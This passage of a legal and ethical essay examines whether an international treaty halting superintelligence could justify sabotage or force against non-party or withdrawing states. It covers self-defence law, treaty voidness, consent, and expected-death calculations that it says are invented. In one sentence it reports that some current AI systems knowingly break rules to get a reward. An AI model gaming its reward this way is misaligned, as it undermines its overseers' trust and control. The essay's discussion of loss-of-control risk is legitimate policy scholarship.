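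Under Article XII, a party may act if H "imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at" superintelligence. This requires the banned activity, such as an oversized training run, to be imminent, rather than an attack. The harm could be years away or might never come. It would also be an unusual kind of attack, because in the scenario that worries MIRI most, H loses control of its own system and its people die with everyone else. If H planned to use the system as a weapon, the case would look more like ordinary self-defence. But merely acquiring a powerful weapon is not an attack, and the International Court of Justice said in 1986 that no general rule limits a state's armaments without its acceptance.

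Defenders of early action answer that imminence matters because it shows that a state has no later chance to protect itself. On this view, a state may act when it has its last chance to do so, even if the attack is some way off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give this argument some support in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, since they think humans could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent.

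It is hard for a state to know when its last chance to act is approaching. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and that the field has no reliable way to predict when they will appear. This uncertainty is a sensible reason to set cautious limits, which do little harm if they turn out to be too low, but a poor reason to bomb a data centre, because the attacker cannot show that this training run, rather than one several years later, is the last it could stop.

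Governments have used similar arguments against nuclear programmes, with mixed results. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. When it destroyed a Syrian one in 2007, few governments protested. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, two days after a round of nuclear talks that both sides had agreed to continue. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* calls the attack the most severe instance so far of a deliberate pattern. In *Retaliatory sovereignty*, Iruobe and Uhumuavbi (2026) argue that claims of self-defence increasingly rest on predictions of risk, which stretch the limits of Article 51 on both timing and evidence. An attack on H would rest on an even more speculative prediction, because the effects of a superintelligence,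 unlike those of a nuclear weapon, have never been observed.

Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that existing law leaves the peacetime development of disruptive military technology to defence contractors and commanders. He proposes a framework that would apply before conflict begins. He identifies a real gap, but new rules on development could fill it without letting each state use force to uphold them.

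**Necessity.** The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that states without many advanced chips could not train frontier models in a reasonable time. If that is right, the parties would seldom need to bomb a state whose chip supply their export controls had limited. The states that could still train such models would mostly be large, and attacking them would be far more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. They add that either country might risk war if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Force would therefore be both necessary and reasonably safe in only a few cases, perhaps including a middle-sized state that had collected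 many chips before the controls began.

The choice of target raises a further problem, because even in a lawful war armies may attack only military objectives. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf amid claims that such facilities supported military targeting, and *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) argues that a commercial data centre which supports military AI may sometimes qualify. H's data centre might worry the parties even if it does nothing for H's army, and it might also hold the records of H's hospitals. Article XII requires parties to limit harm to civilians "subject to mission requirements", whereas the law of war forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, even when the mission requires such attacks.

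A state that claims self-defence judges its own case at first. Article 51 requires it to report to the Security Council immediately, and a court may later find that it was wrong. Article XII keeps this structure but replaces the outside judge with a council of the parties, which H has no part in choosing. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because they wrongly believed that it had weapons of mass destruction. Evidence about AI could be even harder to assess, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is training. Before attacking, a party should at least have to offer H an inspection, and stop its preparations if H accepts. The drafts encourage milder measures but do not make this offer a condition of attacking.

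### Whether the force clause could void the treaty

A treaty that conflicts with the *jus cogens* ban on aggression is void. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory, though not every unlawful use of force is aggression. If Article XII authorises parties to bomb H when they have no right of self-defence, it may well conflict with the ban. The whole agreement would then be void under Article 44(5), including the training limits and inspections, which nobody objects to on these grounds.

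One reply is that lawyers should read Article XII as permitting only what the Charter permits, because the article invokes the Charter. That reading would probably save the treaty, but the clause would then add little. The parties do not need the agreement's permission for a strike that Article 51 allows, and the agreement cannot permit one that Article 51 forbids. The promise not to retaliate would hold only for lawful strikes, since states may not agree to treat aggression as acceptable.

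Governments had this argument over the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, in which Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to take action to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. Cyprus told the Security Council in 1964 that this right could not include the use of force, because the treaty would then conflict with the UN Charter. Turkey relied on the same clause when it invaded in 1974, and no court has settled what the clause allowed.

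Drafters could avoid the danger quite easily by putting Article XII in a treaty of its own, which would protect the training limits if that article turned out to be void. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies expects separate treaties to cover different parts of its proposal. Scher and colleagues concede that an agreement could leave Protective Actions implicit, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to state the threat openly because they think that deters better, but it would have to deter much better to justify risking the rest of the agreement.

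### Former parties

Suppose State K joined the agreement, bought chips and expertise from the other parties, and gave notice of withdrawal twenty years later. Consent does justify some measures against K. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal releases a state from its treaty duties unless the treaty provides otherwise, and Article XV of the agreement does. K knew when it joined that it would have to surrender its large chip clusters if it left. The other parties had also slowed their own programmes because they relied on K. K would wrong them by using what it had gained as a party to overtake them.

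Something similar already exists for nuclear exports. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to reserve a right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also affirmed that a state that leaves remains responsible for breaches it committed while it was a party.

Consent does much less to justify bombing K. States often let foreign troops operate on their territory, but they can normally withdraw that permission. If K's government objects while the aircraft are on their way, its ratification twenty years earlier is poor evidence that it consents to the attack. Force against K therefore needs the same justification as force against H. K's history may help support that justification, because hiding chips it had promised to give up gives others reason to suspect its plans for them.

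The exposure also has no time limit. Citizens of K born after it joined would still live under the clause and could not end it by voting. An obligation that lasted only as long as the chips K obtained from the parties would be easier to defend.

### Exposure to risk without consent

A measure that lacks a legal basis might still be morally justified. The main moral argument for acting against H reverses the complaint about consent, and it runs as follows:

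1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their consent or some other strong justification.
2. A project in H that might produce an uncontrollable superintelligence exposes people everywhere to such a risk.
3. Most of those people have not consented, and H's government cannot consent for people outside H.
4. So H cannot defeat the parties' measures merely by saying that it did not agree to them, because its own project is open to the same objection.

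The argument has some public support. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) reports that in late 2025 about 68,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it is safe. The signatories do not consent to the risk, though they are a tiny part of the world's population. Finke finds evidence of public support for limits in the United States and Britain but notes that data for most other countries are sparse.

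The conclusion removes one of H's objections, but it does not show that any particular measure is justified. It also applies to the parties as much as to H, since American and Chinese companies built their frontier models without asking anyone in H. A coalition that wants to use the argument has to stop its own members first, which the drafts at least propose to do.

One reply is that the second step is disputed. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task, and the rest gave a lower chance. Rendall and colleagues quote a review of the evidence which concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. They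 also report that some current systems knowingly break rules to get a reward, so the concern is no longer purely theoretical. Nielsen (2025) thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give to anyone who had it, which the argument over rogue AI overlooks. If he is right, a project could be dangerous even if its makers kept control of it.

This disagreement weakens both sides' claims to act alone. H may not risk other people's lives just because its own experts think the odds are good, and the parties may not bomb H just because theirs think the odds are bad. The disagreement also makes it hard to say that H ought to have consented, which Estlund's theory requires for H's refusal to be void.

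Another reply is that ordinary life exposes people to risks they never accepted. Airliners fly over houses without the residents' consent, though one might crash into them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that such risks are acceptable when they are part of a fair system that benefits the people exposed. The residents can fly too, and get their post and medicines by air. That defence would not cover a superintelligence project whose gains went mostly to H while the danger fell on everyone. It might well cover a translation model slightly above the training limit, which is presumed under the drafts to be an attempt at superintelligence. The symmetry between H and the parties therefore holds only for projects that pose a serious danger, and a computing threshold is a crude way to identify them.

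The most difficult reply is that a ban also burdens people who did not agree to it. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI. It would leave existing models in use and encourage narrow systems for medicine and science, so people would lose whatever more capable general systems might have given them. If that includes a cure for a common cancer, some people will die before they can receive it. Pavel describes an antipaternalist principle that states are the best judges of what benefits their own citizens. This principle protects H's right to decide whether more capable AI would be good for H, but not whether other countries should bear the risk.

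Robert Nozick's work on risk suggests a compromise. He held that people who forbid a normal activity because it might harm them must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. For example, a town that bans an epileptic man from driving owes him another way to get around, but nobody has to compensate a man for forbidding him to play Russian roulette on other people. The parties therefore owe H something for stopping it from training a large model, such as access to the medical systems they allow themselves, if training is more like driving, but nothing on this ground if it is more like Russian roulette. Most training runs that the drafts would ban are probably closer to driving, so the case for compensation is strong.

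### An illustrative calculation

One could try counting expected deaths to decide whether AI measures against non-parties are justified. The numbers below are invented, except for the approximate world population.

Suppose that sabotaging H's project has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people. The expected cost is 1 per cent of 100 million, or 1 million deaths. Suppose also that a superintelligence might otherwise kill all 8 billion people, and that the sabotage removes this risk completely. It then breaks even when

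risk × 8 billion = 1 million,

which is a risk of 0.0125 per cent, or 1 in 8,000. If the sabotage only halves the risk, the break-even point doubles to 0.025 per cent. In general, the break-even risk is the expected deaths from war divided by 8 billion and by the share of the risk that the sabotage removes. The table shows how it changes.

| Chance and size of war | Expected deaths | Break-even risk if sabotage removes all of it | If it removes half | If it removes one hundredth |
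|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 100 million deaths | 1 million | 0.0125% | 0.025% | 1.25% |
| 10% chance of 100 million deaths | 10 million | 0.125% | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| 10% chance of 1 billion deaths | 100 million | 1.25% | 2.5% | Never breaks even |

Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, which is far above most of these figures. But that estimate covers all AI development, and H's 2,000 chips would account for only a small part of the risk. If H's project contributes a hundredth of the risk, the last column applies. Sabotage then passes the test in the first row but fails in the second, because 10 per cent is below 12.5 per cent. In the third row it would fail even if extinction were otherwise certain. The result depends almost entirely on how much of the risk comes from H and how likely a war is, and nobody can measure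 either with much confidence.

The table also leaves out the benefits that people would forgo. Suppose more capable AI would prevent 1 million deaths a year and a worldwide halt delays it by ten years. The halt would then lead to 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Even if it caused no war and removed the danger completely, it would be expected to save more lives than it lost only if the risk were above 0.125 per cent. However, some philosophers would also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, which would make nearly any risk worth reducing.

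Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed would not decide by this calculation, even if the numbers were reliable. The people who live near H's data centre have done nothing to lose that right. The formula would permit others to kill them if bombing H reduced the danger enough, even if H had no AI project and the danger was somewhere else. On a rights-based view, it matters whether H is responsible for a threat, whether the force is directed at that threat, and whether H had a fair chance to remove it peacefully.

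Rights also protect the people whom H's project endangers, so this view does not always favour H. Many philosophers who believe in rights accept that a great enough catastrophe can override them, but they would ask for good evidence that the catastrophe is likely and that nothing milder would prevent it. A break-even risk of 1 in 8,000 is far too low to count as likely. If that risk were enough, a government could justify attacking any foreign laboratory that worked with dangerous viruses, and other governments could justify attacking its laboratories.

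### Poorer states' claim to a say

Most of the states that could face these measures have no frontier developers, and a common objection in 2026 writing on AI governance is that they have little influence over the rules. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that the leading AI countries, through their companies and research institutions, have a dominant voice in setting ethical principles, technical standards and norms. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) says that using computing thresholds to decide what needs oversight creates a barrier to local innovation, and it calls the result for the Global South "enforced technological underdevelopment". It adds that people there face more immediate dangers from imported surveillance tools, which such thresholds miss.

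The objection has some force against the MIRI drafts, because their limits were set with superintelligence in mind and not policing in Nairobi. It does not show that the limits are wrong, because extinction would kill people in Kenya and California alike. It is also unclear how much a halt would hurt poorer countries. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) warns that more capable AI may widen the gap between countries that already have economic and political power and those that do not. If so, poor countries would gain less from unrestricted development than its supporters promise, and would lose less from a halt.

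The MIRI Technical Governance Team would offer poorer members technical help and access to the coalition's computers, and would pay part of the monitoring costs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes more, including controlled transfers of computing power and algorithms and development funds run through the United Nations and the World Bank. Its proposal is modeled partly on the technology-transfer provisions in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. That precedent is discouraging because many developing countries have long complained that they received little technology in return for accepting the agreement. Such offers would be more convincing if the AI agreement fixed the amounts and let recipients enforce them.

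A state can also benefit from a regime without having a say in it. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) notes that the vast majority of states are not directly involved in international discussions of AI. It gives fairness as one reason to include them but suggests the strongest reason may be practical, since a regime has to be global to be effective. This reason should appeal to the parties themselves, because they will have fewer governments to watch if more governments regard the rules as their own. Including every state does not require giving each one a veto.

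It matters most that non-parties have a say in the measures that do the most harm. The parties may decide among themselves not to sell chips, though they ought to hear from the countries that will go without. For broad sanctions or the use of force, Stilz's condition that representatives of most of the world's peoples must authorise the interference is much more appropriate. The book's draft comes somewhat closer to meeting this condition than Scher and colleagues' version does. The parties to the book's draft elect most of the council that reviews a Protective Action, whereas in Scher and colleagues' version the first reviewers would be the two states most likely to have carried out the action.
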